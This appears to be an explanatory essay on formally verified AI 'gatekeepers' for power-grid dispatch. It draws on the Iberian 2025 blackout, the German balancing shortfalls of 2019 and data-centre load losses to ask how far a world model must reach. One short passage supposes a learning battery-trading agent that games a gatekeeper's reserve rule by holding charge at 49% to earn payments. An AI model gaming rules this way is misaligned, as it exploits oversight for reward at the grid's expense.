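A grid has to control voltage as well as frequency. It controls voltage largely through reactive power, which flows back and forth between pieces of equipment and delivers no energy on average. Voltage falls when there is too little reactive power and rises when there is too much. OGJ's *Task force* (2004) lists a lack of reactive power around FirstEnergy among the causes of the 2003 blackout. Spain had the opposite problem, too much reactive power, on 28 April 2025.

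That day, power flows had begun to swing across the European network. According to heise's *Blackout on the Iberian Peninsula*, French and Spanish operators responded with measures from a common protocol, including lower exports to France. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), from the association of European transmission operators, finds that these measures damped the swings. The measures also left some lines more lightly loaded, which raises voltage, though the voltage was still within the permitted range at that point.

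In Granada, 355 megawatts of wind and solar generation disconnected at 12:32:57. Another 727 megawatts disconnected in Badajoz 19 seconds later, and 928 megawatts across five provinces a second after that. Some of these generators had been absorbing reactive power, so losing them raised the voltage and caused others to disconnect. By 12:33:21, the alternating-current lines to France and Morocco had also disconnected. Spain lost all 25,638 megawatts of its demand and Portugal all 5,900 of its own, according to Digital Substation.

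Automatic systems on the Spanish grid disconnected customers as designed, but this didn't help because the problem was too much voltage. Cutting demand relieves a shortage of power, but it also unloads the lines, which tends to raise voltage further. A gatekeeper whose backup plan is to cut demand would have had the same problem. Checking the operators' earlier measures against a specification that covered only frequency and power swings would not have been enough either, because the danger was building up in the voltage.

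ENTSO-E's list of causes is almost entirely a list of things connected to the Spanish grid:

- Many wind and solar plants kept a fixed ratio between reactive power and output, so they did not respond to changes in voltage.
- Some conventional stations did not absorb reactive power as the rules required, and the rules set no financial penalty for this.
- Operators switched reactors, devices that absorb reactive power, by hand. At 12:32 they had about 58% of the reactor capacity connected and no time to connect the rest.
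- Spain allowed up to 435 kilovolts on its 400-kilovolt network, compared with 420 in Portugal, which left little room before generators disconnected.
- Many generators had protection settings that diverged from the requirements or did not suit the needs of the system.

A gatekeeper whose model assumed that every generator followed the rules could have validly proved that the voltage would stay within limits, and the blackout would still have happened. Engineers would have improved that model by testing generators and inspecting their settings, while adding the gas network would have made no difference. Enlarging the grid itself would probably not have helped either. ENTSO-E board chair Damian Cortinas told Reuters that doubling the interconnection with other countries would not have prevented the blackout, The Sun (Malaysia) reported.

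The case is not clear-cut, because what counts as "inside the grid" depends on whose grid is meant. Red Eléctrica, the Spanish transmission operator, runs the high-voltage lines, while other companies run the local networks and households own many of the solar panels. ENTSO-E found that generators smaller than 1 megawatt also disconnected, though part of its evidence came from a single company that makes inverters, the devices that connect solar panels to the grid. These losses increased the flow from the transmission grid into the local networks and changed the load on the lines. Rooftop panels are a neighbouring system for a gatekeeper that models only the high-voltage grid, so the argument for moving the boundary holds here, but only by one step, because the panels themselves depend mostly on sunlight.

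Getting the data for that step may be harder than writing the model. ECO News' *Without blaming anyone for the blackout, experts recommend improving monitoring* reports that a lack of cooperation from entities in Spain hindered the expert panel's conclusions, while the Portuguese and French transmission operators delivered their data on time. The panel had 49 members, a legal mandate and just over ten months. A gatekeeper would need much of the same information before a blackout, and it would have to be current.

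Once the generators started to disconnect, there was too little time for most interventions, since only 24 seconds passed between the loss in Granada and the break with France. According to a section of ENTSO-E's full report reproduced by the blog Gruizlegal (2026), the voltage was more than 10% above its nominal level for 16 seconds, but Europe's incident scale counts a voltage violation only after 30 seconds. The earlier swings met none of the scale's criteria. The scale is designed to classify incidents afterwards rather than warn of them, but a gatekeeper that monitored its assumptions with similar thresholds would have called for the backup only after the grid had collapsed.

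The useful decisions came before 12:32. A gatekeeper with an accurate model of Spanish generators might have required operators to keep more reactors ready to connect before approving the measures against the swings. This is speculative, because low voltage during the swings had forced operators to disconnect reactors shortly before they needed them again. But somebody with a better model of the same grid could have made that decision in minutes.

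### Weather acts on the grid, but the grid doesn't act on the weather

Weather is the easiest outside system to keep beyond the world model's boundary. A dispatcher's orders can't change tonight's temperature, so the gatekeeper can take a forecast, put error bounds around it, and require the order to be safe at all temperatures within those bounds. To set the bounds, it needs only a record of past forecast errors, not a model of the atmosphere.

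The Texas storm shows roughly how wide the bounds have to be. ERCOT's customers would have used an estimated 76,819 megawatts at the peak on 15 February if nobody had disconnected them. The forecast from five days before was off by 9%, or nearly 6,900 megawatts. That is about three times the 2,300 megawatts that ERCOT kept as a minimum reserve in case it suddenly lost its two largest units. The forecast from one day before was off by only about 40 megawatts, but that must have been partly luck, because the Southwest Power Pool's forecast for the same day was about 3% off. Bounds of several per cent would be expensive but not unreasonable, and a gatekeeper that checks orders for the next half hour can use much narrower ones.

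Bounds on the temperature don't specify its effects on the grid, however. Although the dependence on weather runs in one direction, weather can affect the grid in several ways at once. In Texas, the cold raised demand and froze power stations and gas wells on the same night. A disturbance set that includes the worst case of all three together covers that night, though it may require more reserve than anyone will pay for. Treating the three effects as independent would repeat the mistake with the two compressors, because the cold causes all three.

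Some systems depend on the grid but have little effect on it, at least over a few hours. The Iberian blackout halted trains (Euronews, 2026), but a stopped train does little to the grid beyond ceasing to draw power from it. In Texas, burst pipes and power cuts lowered water pressure, and authorities told more than 14 million people in cities including Austin, Houston and San Antonio to boil their drinking water. Like hospitals, rail and water systems need to be in the world model only if the specification covers harm to their users.

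### Gas and telecoms depend on the grid in return

Error bounds are less reliable for gas than for weather. Records of past gas supply mostly come from days when the wells and processing plants had electricity. If a dispatcher's order cuts off that electricity, supply can fall outside bounds that had held for years. To account for this, the gatekeeper needs to allow for a much larger loss of gas supply, or have data on which facilities the order would affect, or have confirmation that those facilities have their own generators.

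A small calculation shows how the loop changes an order. Suppose that each megawatt of demand a dispatcher cuts eventually costs the grid *k* megawatts of gas-fired generation, because some of the disconnected customers produce gas. A cut of *C* megawatts then relieves the grid by only (1 − *k*)*C*. To gain *R* megawatts of relief, the dispatcher has to cut

*C* = *R* / (1 − *k*).

If *k* is 0.1, gaining 1,000 megawatts requires cutting about 1,111 megawatts of demand. If *k* is 0.5, it requires cutting 2,000, and if *k* is 1, cutting demand gains nothing. Nobody knows the value for Texas. FERC and NERC could not separate the effects of the deliberate cuts from those of the storm damage, since both took power from gas facilities over the same days. The choice of circuits also matters more than any average, because *k* could be close to zero in a residential district and very high on a line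 that feeds a gas processing plant.

The loop is also slow, because gas in storage and in the pipelines can keep power stations running for a while after production falls. This delay gives operators time to reconnect a gas plant if they learn that it has lost power. But a gatekeeper whose specification covers only the next hour would miss the dependence and approve a cut that worsens the power shortage the following evening.

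Telecoms also depend on electricity. The Iberian blackout cut internet and telephone connections while engineers in many places had to coordinate the restart of two national grids. None of the three blackouts began with a telecoms failure. The closest case was the failure of FirstEnergy's alarm software, which was internal to the company. These events therefore support including telecoms in a model of how the grid recovers, but they provide much less evidence about whether everyday dispatch needs a model that includes them.

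Even for recovery, backup power may be a better answer than a larger model. ECO News reports that Klaus Kaschnitz, who co-led the Iberian investigation, suggested guaranteeing telecoms for at least 24 hours during a widespread outage. Restoration took 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain, according to Digital Substation. If batteries and generators could keep telecoms running for 24 hours, a gatekeeper could treat telecoms as available throughout a restart of that length, because they would not lose power before the grid was restored.

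Somebody would still have to check that the batteries and generators work. During the Iberian recovery, some of the units meant to restart the grid without outside power failed to do so, heise reports. *Spain's competition regulator denounces Red Eléctrica for coordination failures* (González, October 2026) reports the regulator's warning that nobody had ever fully tested the restoration process.

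## What changes when the neighbour is a market, a data centre or another AI?

Weather and gas pressure do not depend on a gatekeeper's rules, but electricity traders read the rules and look for the cheapest way to operate under them. An AI agent trained to earn money from a battery may learn to do the same without anyone intending it. Because a gatekeeper introduces new rules, records of how these neighbours behaved under the old ones may not predict what they will do next.

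In the earlier notation, a proof had to hold for every disturbance *d* in a fixed set *D*. When the neighbour is a trader, the disturbance is partly a response:

*d* = *h*(state of the grid, gatekeeper's rules).

Engineers who fit *h* to past data learn it only under the rules that applied at the time. Economists call this the Lucas critique. In an example from Dalrymple and colleagues, a million miles without an intervention suggests that a self-driving car rarely fails, but the estimate may stop holding if human drivers get used to such cars and drive more aggressively around them. They use the example to show the limits of testing, and it applies equally to a world model built from test data.

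### The German shortfalls of June 2019

In Germany, electricity suppliers and traders manage accounts called balancing groups, where the power fed in must match the power taken out in every 15-minute period. If an account is short, the transmission operators make up the difference from reserve and charge an imbalance price. On 6, 12 and 25 June 2019, the accounts as a whole were badly short.

The physical grid was working. Bundesregierung's *Gefährdung der Versorgungssicherheit durch Engpässe in der Stromerzeugung*, the federal government's answer to a parliamentary question, describes the networks as in their normal state and day-ahead prices as moderate. The members of parliament who asked the question claimed that supply would probably have collapsed without massive imports, but this was not a finding. The operators called the deviations "massive", and the energy regulator, Bundesnetzagentur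 (2020), concluded that the usual causes, such as power station failures or swings in renewable output, could not explain deviations so severe.

Germany's four transmission operators gave a first explanation in July, in *Systembilanzabweichung 06.06.19, 12.06.19, 25/26.06.19* (2019). They attributed much of the trouble on 6 and 12 June to a fast-moving storm front, which caused errors in forecasts of wind and, to a lesser extent, solar output. On 12 June, the EPEX power exchange also carried out maintenance between 9 and 10 a.m., which left traders few ways to correct their errors. On 25 June, the accounts were still short even though the forecasts were about right.

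The operators attributed what happened that day to prices. They estimated that on all three days, power on the intraday market, where companies trade until shortly before delivery, cost far more than the imbalance price. Prices for single quarter-hours reached €1,300 per megawatt-hour. If the imbalance price were €300 (an invented figure), a company short by 100 megawatts for a quarter of an hour could buy the missing 25 megawatt-hours for €32,500 or stay short and pay €7,500. It could also sell power it didn't have at €1,300 and pay €300 for failing to deliver. The operators had themselves bought power on the exchange to support the grid, and they asked for an investigation into whether the sellers had delivered it. A gatekeeper whose model assumed that purchased power always arrives would have approved the operators' purchases as a remedy.

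The imbalance price was low partly because the rules tied it to the average hourly price, which stayed moderate while quarter-hour prices soared. A surcharge applied once the operators had activated 80% of their two main kinds of reserve, but emergency power from abroad and the operators' purchases on the exchange did not count towards the 80%. The procedure for choosing reserve suppliers also favoured bids with low energy prices, which pulled the imbalance price down further and so weakened the incentive to avoid needing reserve.

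Within days, the operators brought forward a planned increase in reserve, adding about 1,000 megawatts, and reminded companies of their duties. The regulator then proposed a tighter balancing duty, a change to the 80% rule, and faster delivery of metering data to the operators (bne, 2019). bne, an association of energy companies, thought these measures would raise costs without solving the problem, and wanted a reform of the reserve markets instead. BDEW (2019), a larger industry association, objected that the cause was still unknown. The regulator adopted a package of measures that December. In April 2020, it found that five companies had failed to manage their accounts properly, a finding equivalent to a warning. It ruled that companies may not enter generation in their forecasts that isn't available to them, and that they may not manage an account by watching the balance of the whole German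 system while ignoring what their own plants produce.

The evidence for a price effect is good for 25 June and weaker for the other two days, when bad forecasts and bad incentives coincided. None of the three proposed measures required predicting what a trader would do.

### One fault and 1,500 megawatts of data centres

A data centre's equipment reacts to voltage rather than prices, but its owner chooses the settings to protect computers, not the grid. NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*, published in January 2025, shows that when many owners make the same choice, their demand can fall at the same time.

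At about 7 p.m. on 10 July 2024, a lightning arrestor failed on a 230-kilovolt line, causing a permanent fault. PJM, which runs the grid across much of the eastern United States, places the event in the zone of Dominion, a utility in Virginia. Automatic switches at each end of the line tried three times to restore it, but the fault was still there each time. This caused six voltage dips in 82 seconds, none longer than 66 milliseconds. The grid's protection cleared the fault correctly each time.

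Data centres use batteries or flywheels to keep their computers running through a voltage dip, and many then return to the grid automatically. Some sites also count dips. Typically, three within a minute cause the site to switch to its backup supply and stay there until somebody reconnects it by hand. Bauer (2025), in *Large Load Disturbance & Industry Efforts*, calls this "3 strikes you're out". In one incident, the grid lost about 1,500 megawatts of load, all of it data centres, which grid operators had not expected. About 1,260 megawatts of that disconnected at the third dip, 16 seconds after the first, and did not return for hours.

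A model that treated the sites as independent would have given this event a probability of almost zero. Suppose 25 sites of 50 megawatts leave the grid independently, each once in 1,000 hours on average. The chance of all 25 leaving in a given hour is then 1 in 10⁷⁵. A shared rule of thumb and a shared voltage were enough to make the Virginia sites fail together, even without identical equipment. Switching to backup after three dips is a reasonable precaution for one building, but across a region it turned one fault into a common-cause failure.

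The grid's settings were part of the cause, since its switches produced the dips that the data centres counted. With the typical threshold of three dips in a minute, waiting slightly more than a minute before each later round of attempts to reconnect the line would have kept the count at two. However, the line would have stayed out of service longer whenever the fault was brief. A gatekeeper would need one fact about the data centres to choose that delay, rather than a model of them.

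The 2024 loss did no harm. Frequency peaked at 60.047 hertz, voltage rose to 7% above normal, and operators lowered the voltage by disconnecting capacitor banks. A second event in February 2025 was about the same size. Then on 22 July 2026, according to PJM, another 230-kilovolt line failed in Northern Virginia, and data centres drawing 2,970 megawatts disconnected from the grid. This raised the voltage, which caused a second wave of disconnections totalling 1,099 megawatts. PJM puts the total loss at about 3,800 megawatts, based on the fall in demand across its whole area from 99,984 to 96,205 megawatts. It restored the balance within nine minutes. A gatekeeper with bounds based on the two earlier events would have allowed for less than half of this loss, and a model that treated each site separately would have missed the second wave.

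### NERC's move into the data centre

NERC's mandatory standards did not apply to data centres, so it could only send alerts to grid companies. Replies to the first alert, sent in September 2025, showed that the companies generally lacked adequate methods for dealing with data-centre customers. The second, *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026), set out seven "essential actions" in May 2026. Companies had to report their progress but faced no penalty if they took none of the actions.

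Much of the May alert is about modelling. It asks grid planners to collect the settings of a site's backup supplies and protective relays, the voltage at which the site would reconnect, how fast its demand can rise and fall, and the split between computing and cooling. It also asks them to find out what the computers are for, and to review the site again if the owner converts it from cryptocurrency mining to AI training. This is good evidence for premise 5, that engineers respond to a troublesome neighbour by modelling it. These planners are human and have no proof to complete, yet they have still extended their models to the equipment inside a customer's building.

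On 16 July 2026, FERC ordered NERC to file mandatory standards by the end of the year (*Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration*, 2026). Six days later, PJM had the largest loss of data centres in its history. NERC's August drafts would require owners of large sites to supply modelling data at least every 13 months, record disturbances and obey the grid operators' instructions (Meier, 2026, *NERC Computational Load Update*). The standards passed NERC's final ballot in October and cover sites of 50 megawatts or more (Walton, 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*). NERC and PJM each submitted proposals to FERC in November (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*).

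This first phase does not include a ride-through rule, which would require sites to stay connected during brief disturbances. PJM expects one from NERC in 2027. Obeying instructions is a poor substitute, because sites disconnect within seconds. NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) says such losses leave little or no room for a real-time response. Texas moved faster, and its ride-through rules took effect in August 2026, according to *Grid operators need data center ride-through rules that protect reliability* (Cooper, 2026).

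### AI agents and gatekeepers that model one another

PSAL Oxford's *ARIA SAGEflex* describes a plan for many learning agents to coordinate millions of electric vehicles, heat pumps and batteries, because a central dispatcher could not handle the computing and communication. Such agents could become a common cause, as the counting rule did. If 400,000 home batteries run the same software, and each can switch from supplying 3 kilowatts to drawing 3, one change in price could move demand by 2,400 megawatts, the output of all six gas-fired stations in the earlier example.

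Agents that keep learning may also adapt to the gatekeeper. If a gatekeeper makes the dispatcher pay for extra reserve whenever a region's batteries are less than half full, and battery owners are among the sellers, an agent rewarded for income could learn by trial and error to keep its batteries at 49%. This example is hypothetical, but the incentive resembles the one German traders had in June 2019.

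The neighbour might also have a gatekeeper of its own. Suppose two grids share a pipeline with enough gas for 1,000 megawatts of generation, and each has gas-fired stations that can generate up to 800. Each gatekeeper must make sure the two grids together don't exceed 1,000, and both decide at the same moment.

| What each gatekeeper expects of the other | What it approves | Total for both grids |
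|---|---|---|
| Anything up to 800 MW | 200 MW | 400 MW |
| 200 MW, because the other assumes the worst | 800 MW | 1,600 MW |
| 800 MW, because the other expects 200 | 200 MW | 400 MW |
| 500 MW, by agreement | 500 MW | 1,000 MW |

If each gatekeeper assumes the worst about the other, both approve 200 megawatts, which is safe but wastes 600. If each models the other as cautious, both approve 800 and the pipeline runs short. If each then expects the other to approve 800, both return to 200, and the answer keeps alternating with each further level of reasoning. Each gatekeeper's model is right only if the other uses a different one.

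It would help if the gatekeepers decided one after the other. If the first approves 800 megawatts and the second can see this, the second approves 200 and the pipeline can supply both, although the second grid's operators may resent always going second. A fixed share of 500 megawatts each also works, and neither gatekeeper needs information about how the other reasons. But it leaves gas unused on days when one grid needs 700 and the other 300.

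### Proofs that allow for every behaviour

Dalrymple and colleagues answer the objection that people are too hard to model by proposing a nondeterministic model and a proof that covers every behaviour it allows. They note that an accurate model of human behaviour would itself be a general AI. The same reply should apply to markets and AI agents.

The reply is logically valid. If the set contains every trade a company can make, it already contains the trades the company will think of after reading the gatekeeper's rules. A learning agent can't invalidate the proof either, as long as the set includes everything the agent's batteries can physically do.

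Suppose a region has 4,000 megawatts of data centres and a grid that can withstand the sudden loss of 1,500 megawatts of demand. If nothing rules out all the sites disconnecting at once, the gatekeeper may have no order it can approve. In the gas example it could limit the power stations to 1,000 megawatts, but the dispatcher doesn't control the data centres, so rearranging power stations doesn't reduce the possible loss. The dispatcher would have to find enough stations that can cut their output almost instantly, and equipment to hold the voltage down. Refusing every order wouldn't make the grid safe, because the backup controller would face the same possible loss of 4,000 megawatts.

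If a ride-through rule requires sites to stay connected through dips like those of July 2024, and testing shows that at most 10% of the load would disconnect anyway, the possible loss falls to 400 megawatts and ordinary orders can pass. Engineers can then remove most of the dangerous behaviours from the set of possible behaviours without working out when any owner would want to disconnect.

Position limits do something similar for traders. If each of 40 companies may be short by at most 50 megawatts, the total can't exceed 2,000, even if all 40 run short at once for the same reason or by secret agreement. Unlike the calculation that went wrong with the compressors, this bound doesn't depend on the companies acting independently. But somebody has to add up the positions correctly, because a company could split itself in two to double its limit. In 2019, the German operators couldn't even combine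 one company's accounts across their four zones, because the balancing contract didn't allow them to exchange the data.

Price limits are weaker. An imbalance price that always exceeds the market price, or a cap on quarter-hour prices, can take away the profit from running short, but neither can stop a company from running short by mistake, as happened during the storm front of June 2019. A proof can use a price rule to exclude deliberate shortfalls only if it assumes that companies don't knowingly lose money. This assumes much less than a full model of their trading would, but it is still an assumption about behaviour.

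All these limits fail if companies ignore them. The German companies already had a contractual duty to balance their accounts, and Spanish power stations had a duty to absorb reactive power in 2025. Checking compliance requires some of the modelling that the limits were meant to avoid. In Texas, ERCOT requires detailed dynamic models from data centres to verify that they can meet its ride-through rules, according to Willkie Farr & Gallagher's *FERC Orders New Reliability Standards for Data Centers and Other Computational Loads* (2026). But these narrower models need only predict whether a site would stay connected at a given voltage, and engineers can test that on the equipment.

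The grid operator can enforce some limits without relying on the customer or its software. For example, a circuit breaker can stop a customer from drawing more than an agreed amount of power. But no device on the grid's side can make a data centre keep drawing power, so ride-through (staying connected during a grid disturbance) will always depend on the customer's equipment.

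## How far do the dependencies reach, and when does a larger model stop helping?

A ride-through rule or a position limit can spare engineers from modelling one troublesome neighbouring system. But the argument for boundary creep assumes that each neighbour added to the model brings in others that raise the same difficulty, and this is its least certain premise. Whether this chain ends depends on how far failures spread and on whether enlarging the model still improves it.

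### Four kinds of link

*Identifying, understanding, and analyzing critical infrastructure interdependencies* (Rinaldi, Peerenboom and Kelly, 2001) sorts the links between infrastructures into four classes. A Penn State World Campus course on health care infrastructure reproduces the paper's definitions and examples.

| Class | What connects the two systems | Their example | An example from the grid |
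|---|---|---|---|
| Physical | Each needs something the other produces | A railway and a coal-fired power station | Gas compressors and gas-fired power stations |
| Cyber | One needs information that the other carries | Computerised control of a power grid | A control room that reads line flows over a telecoms link |
| Geographic | A local event can hit both because they are close together | A power line and a fibre-optic cable under the same bridge | Cold that freezes gas wells and power stations on one night |
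| Logical | Some other mechanism, often human decisions | Cheap petrol that fills the roads with holidaymakers | German traders who ran short when the imbalance price was low |

Distance means something different for each class of dependency. For geographic links it is measured in kilometres, and for physical and cyber links it is the number of connections along the way. Logical links may involve no distance at all, since two data centres a hundred kilometres apart can disconnect together if their owners chose the same setting. Engineers therefore can't expect a circle drawn around the grid to contain everything that matters.

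Logical links are also the easiest to overlook. *Modeling Logical Interdependencies* argues that most research on cascading failures concentrates on visible technical connections, while a rule that looks routine in normal times can become the decisive path for a disruption. The data centres' practice of counting voltage dips fits this description well. In *SoK*, a review of AI security in critical infrastructure, Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026) add that shared software and AI models can create paths that a physical map does not show. They offer this as a definition, not a measurement, so it does not indicate how often such paths occur.

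### How two coupled networks collapse

*Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009) presents an alarming theory of coupled systems. It models a network of power stations and a network of computers that control them. Each power station depends on one computer and each computer on one power station, with the pairs chosen at random. A station or computer works only if its partner works and it is still connected to the main part of its own network, so a failure in either network can spread to the other.

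1. Some power stations fail, and their computers fail with them.
2. The power network breaks into pieces. Stations outside the largest piece stop working, along with their computers.
3. The loss of those computers breaks up the computer network. Computers outside its largest piece stop working, along with their power stations.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until nothing more breaks off or nothing is left.

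To calculate the outcome, let *P*(*x*) be the share of surviving nodes that belong to the largest piece when a random share *x* of all nodes has survived. In a randomly wired network with *k* links per node on average, *P* is the largest solution of

*P* = 1 − e^(−*kxP*).

Applying this formula to each network in turn gives the course of the cascade. If each node has four links on average and 45% of the power stations fail at the start, the equations give these figures:

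| Stage | Network that breaks up | Share of nodes still working |
|---|---|---|
| Initial failure | None yet | 55% |
| 1 | Power stations | 46% |
| 2 | Computers | 35% |
| 3 | Power stations | 28% |
| 4 | Computers | 21% |
| 5 | Power stations | 11% |
| 6 | Computers | 0% |

A power network that didn't depend on computers would have stopped at the first stage, with 46% of its stations working.

The coupled pair survives only if the share of nodes left after the initial failure is at least 2.4554/*k*, compared with 1/*k* for a single network. With four links per node, the pair collapses once the initial failure exceeds 38.6%. About 31% of the nodes keep working just below that point, but practically none do just above it. A single network shrinks gradually as nodes fail and keeps working until it has lost 75% of them. Highly connected nodes make a single network resistant to random failures,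 but they help much less in a coupled pair because they may depend on nodes with very few links.

If real infrastructure behaved like this, a model would have to include every neighbour, however distant. A small mistake about the initial failure could also change the prediction from a damaged grid to total collapse.

### When coupling reduces the risk

In Buldyrev and colleagues' model, links between networks can only pass on failures. Brummitt, D'Souza and Leicht (2011), in *Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks*, studied links that can also relieve a network of load. In their model, load arrives at random, and a node that reaches its capacity sheds its load onto its neighbours, which may then overflow too. They simulated two networks of 2,000 nodes, in which each node had three links inside its own network and, with probability *p*, one link to the other network.

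Raising *p* from 0.001 to about 0.075 cut the chance of a cascade through more than half of one network by 70%, because the other network absorbed the excess load. Adding links beyond that point made large cascades more likely again. When one network had more capacity than the other, the best level of *p* was about 0.3 for the stronger network and about 0.05 for the weaker one.

This helps a gatekeeper that protects one grid more than it helps everyone else. The largest cascades across the two networks combined grew as links were added, mainly because the new links added capacity and therefore load. A gatekeeper whose specification covers only one grid could approve a connection that makes a regional blackout worse. The load in this model doesn't follow the laws of electricity, as Brummitt and colleagues acknowledge, so the numbers don't carry over to real grids.

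Korkali, Veneman and colleagues (2014), in *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependency*, modelled the flow of electricity through the Polish grid. When a line fails in their model, its power moves onto other lines and may overload them. They connected some or all of the grid's nodes to a communication network, through which a control centre could measure overloads and cut supply or demand before more lines failed. After 5% of the nodes had failed at random, the effect of the coupling depended on what a failure in one network did to the other.

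| Version | How failures cross between the networks | Effect of more coupling |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal | Communication equipment keeps working on batteries | Helps |
| Non-ideal | Communication equipment may fail where customers lose power | Helps |
| Vulnerable | Generators and customers disconnect as soon as their communication link fails | Harms |

When Korkali and colleagues ran Buldyrev and colleagues' cascade on the same grid for comparison, coupling always did harm. The Polish model has 2,886 links among 2,383 nodes, an average of about 2.42 per node, slightly below the threshold of 2.4554. If engineers had wired the grid at random and paired every node with a computer, almost any failure would have destroyed it. Real grids lose lines every day without collapsing, so the simpler theory must omit something important, and batteries and control are good candidates.

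Korkali and colleagues say the vulnerable version departs from industry design standards. A 2004 flood in Rome resembled the milder versions. *Time-based critical infrastructure dependency analysis for large-scale and cross-sectoral failures* (Stergiopoulos, Kotzanikolaou and colleagues, 2016) recounts that a broken pipe put a major telecoms building out of action, and the electricity distributor ACEA lost remote monitoring and control of its network. The paper also lists effects such as closed check-in desks at Fiumicino airport and delays at banks, but no blackout.

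A gatekeeper's engineers need to know whether power stations keep running when they lose their control link. They can test this without modelling the telecoms network. An AI dispatcher might turn a mild dependence on telecoms into a harmful one if power stations shut down when no new order arrives.

### How quickly effects fade

Records of actual disruptions suggest that most chains are short. Stergiopoulos and colleagues cite statistics from media reports showing that cascades between infrastructures were more common than expected but rarely reached systems four or five links away. Luiijf, Nieuwenhuijs and colleagues (2010) studied failures in Europe in *Empirical findings on European critical infrastructure dependencies*, using a database of more than 4,500 serious disruptions worldwide. They found that fewer sectors set off cascades than in many models, and that reports hardly ever mentioned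 two systems depending on each other.

Chains might be short because each link passes on only some failures. Stergiopoulos and colleagues multiply the likelihoods along a chain to estimate how often a failure reaches the end. If each link passes on a failure 30% of the time (an invented figure), only 0.8% of failures get through four links. But this estimate works only if each link's likelihood already accounts for causes the earlier failures shared, such as a storm that weakened every system at once. News reports may also miss distant effects, because a journalist who writes that a blackout stopped the trains has little reason to trace what the train stoppage disrupted. The database also ended in June 2009, long before the Texas blackouts, in which gas and power did depend on each other.

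More recent simulations also find limited cascades. Graham, Webster and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Calibrated Climate Outage Stress Testing for Joint Power-Communication Networks*, used US outage records to set the relative severity of four storms and disasters on a standard test grid with a communication network attached. Between 68 and 158 pieces of equipment failed at the start, and the cascades added 18 to 25 more before settling within three steps. The size of the initial failures was partly a modelling choice, because the number of customers without power doesn't convert directly into failed substations on a test grid.

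Short chains can still do a lot of damage. Mühlhofer, Bresch and Koks, in *Infrastructure failure cascades quintuple risk of storm and flood-induced service disruptions*, find that cascades multiply the risk of disruption to basic services by five. Short chains could produce this increase, because a single power failure can directly affect hospitals, phones and transport. For a gatekeeper whose specification covers harm to people, the number of systems one link away may be a bigger problem than the length of the chain.

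Within a single network, control theory gives a reason for effects to fade. Zhou and Matias (2026), in *Spatiotemporal Response Decay for Near-Optimal Distributed LQR via System Level Synthesis*, proved that under an optimal controller, the response to a local disturbance shrinks exponentially with time and distance. At a distance of *d* links and after *t* time steps, it is at most

*C* ρ^(*t* + *c* · max(*d* − *vt*, 0)),

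where ρ is between 0 and 1, *v* limits how many links the disturbance can cross per step, and *C* and *c* are positive constants. None of these depends on the size of the network. If effects halve with each link, for example, those beyond seven links are below 1% of the original, and those beyond fourteen are below 0.01%. A hundredfold gain in precision only doubles the distance that engineers have to cover.

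The theorem assumes a linear system whose parts directly affect only their near neighbours, and a controller that can stabilise it equally well at any size. *Decaying Sensitivity of the Zero Solution* (2026) extends results of this type to some nonlinear systems. But Zhou and Matias's network stays the same, whereas in a blackout lines disconnect and the network changes. Korkali and colleagues note that the next line to fail may then be hundreds of miles away.

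Outage records show that most transmission outages stay contained, but some spread. Dobson, Maldonado and Anitescu (2024), in *The statistical spread of transmission outages on a fast protection time scale*, grouped lines that disconnected within the same minute on two American grids, using 19 years of records from the north-west and 12 from New York. In both, 93% of the groups consisted of a single line. Larger groups were rare, but not as rare as an exponential law would predict. The probability fell to about 6% of its former value each time the number of lines doubled, so a group of twenty was about 6% as likely as a group of ten. Under an exponential law in which the probability fell to 6% with each additional line, a group of twenty would be less than a trillionth as likely as a group of ten.

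*SPARC* (Shreedhar, Vermeulen and colleagues, 2026) provides an even sharper exception. It maps the substations that probably feed Europe's internet exchange points, the sites where networks pass traffic to one another, and simulates removing the 5% of substations through which most of the shortest paths across the grid run. This directly cut power to only 0.1% of the exchanges' sites. But it also split the grid into 646 islands, and the share without power rose to between 8.8% and 51.7%, depending on which islands could balance their own supply and demand. The simulation ignores power flows and line limits, so the range is rough. Even so, a gatekeeper with a perfect list of the substations that feed each site would have missed nearly all of these outages.

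Backup power limited the consequences. If every site had fuel for 12 hours, none would go offline in a grid split that operators repaired within two hours, as they did in Europe in 2006. Every affected site would go offline in a 16-hour outage like Spain's in 2025. So a gatekeeper that checks orders for the next half hour may be able to leave these sites out of its model, but one that plans a restart has to include them.

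### An error budget for the world model

Modelling distant systems may not be worthwhile even if they still matter a little, because each addition to the model can be wrong. The (1 − ε)ⁿ bound from Dalrymple and colleagues allows a chance of failure of roughly *n*ε, where ε is the error rate per step and *n* is the number of steps, as long as *n*ε is small. Over 100 five-minute steps, or a little more than eight hours, an error rate of 1 in 100,000 per step allows about a 0.1% chance of failure, 5 in 100,000 allows about 0.5%, and 8 in 100,000 allows about 0.8%.

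A second risk, called unmodelled risk in the budget below, is the chance that something the proof leaves out causes an unsafe outcome over the same eight hours. The figures in the budget are invented.

| What the model includes | Unmodelled risk | Model error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid only | 2.0% | 0.1% | 2.1% |
| Grid and gas | 0.3% | 0.5% | 0.8% |
| Grid, gas and telecoms | 0.2% | 0.8% | 1.0% |

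Adding gas is clearly worthwhile because it removes 1.7 percentage points of unmodelled risk and adds only 0.4 of model error. Adding telecoms removes 0.1 and adds 0.3, so the third model supports a weaker guarantee than the second, even though it covers more of the world. Engineers can therefore use the budget as a stopping rule, adding a neighbour only if it removes more unmodelled risk than it adds in model error.

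The sum is a valid upper bound even if the two risks overlap, because the chance that at least one of two things happens is never greater than their chances added together. The sum is pessimistic because it counts every modelling error as harmful. If only one in ten of the new errors in the telecoms model could cause harm, they would add 0.03 points of risk rather than 0.3, and telecoms would be worth including after all.

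A bigger difficulty is finding the figures. Engineers can estimate model error, at least on ordinary days, by comparing predictions with measurements. Unmodelled risk is harder to estimate because it comes from things they left out, including some that nobody thought of. The engineers in that example would have put a very small number in the first column before anyone noticed that the gas compressors shared a substation.

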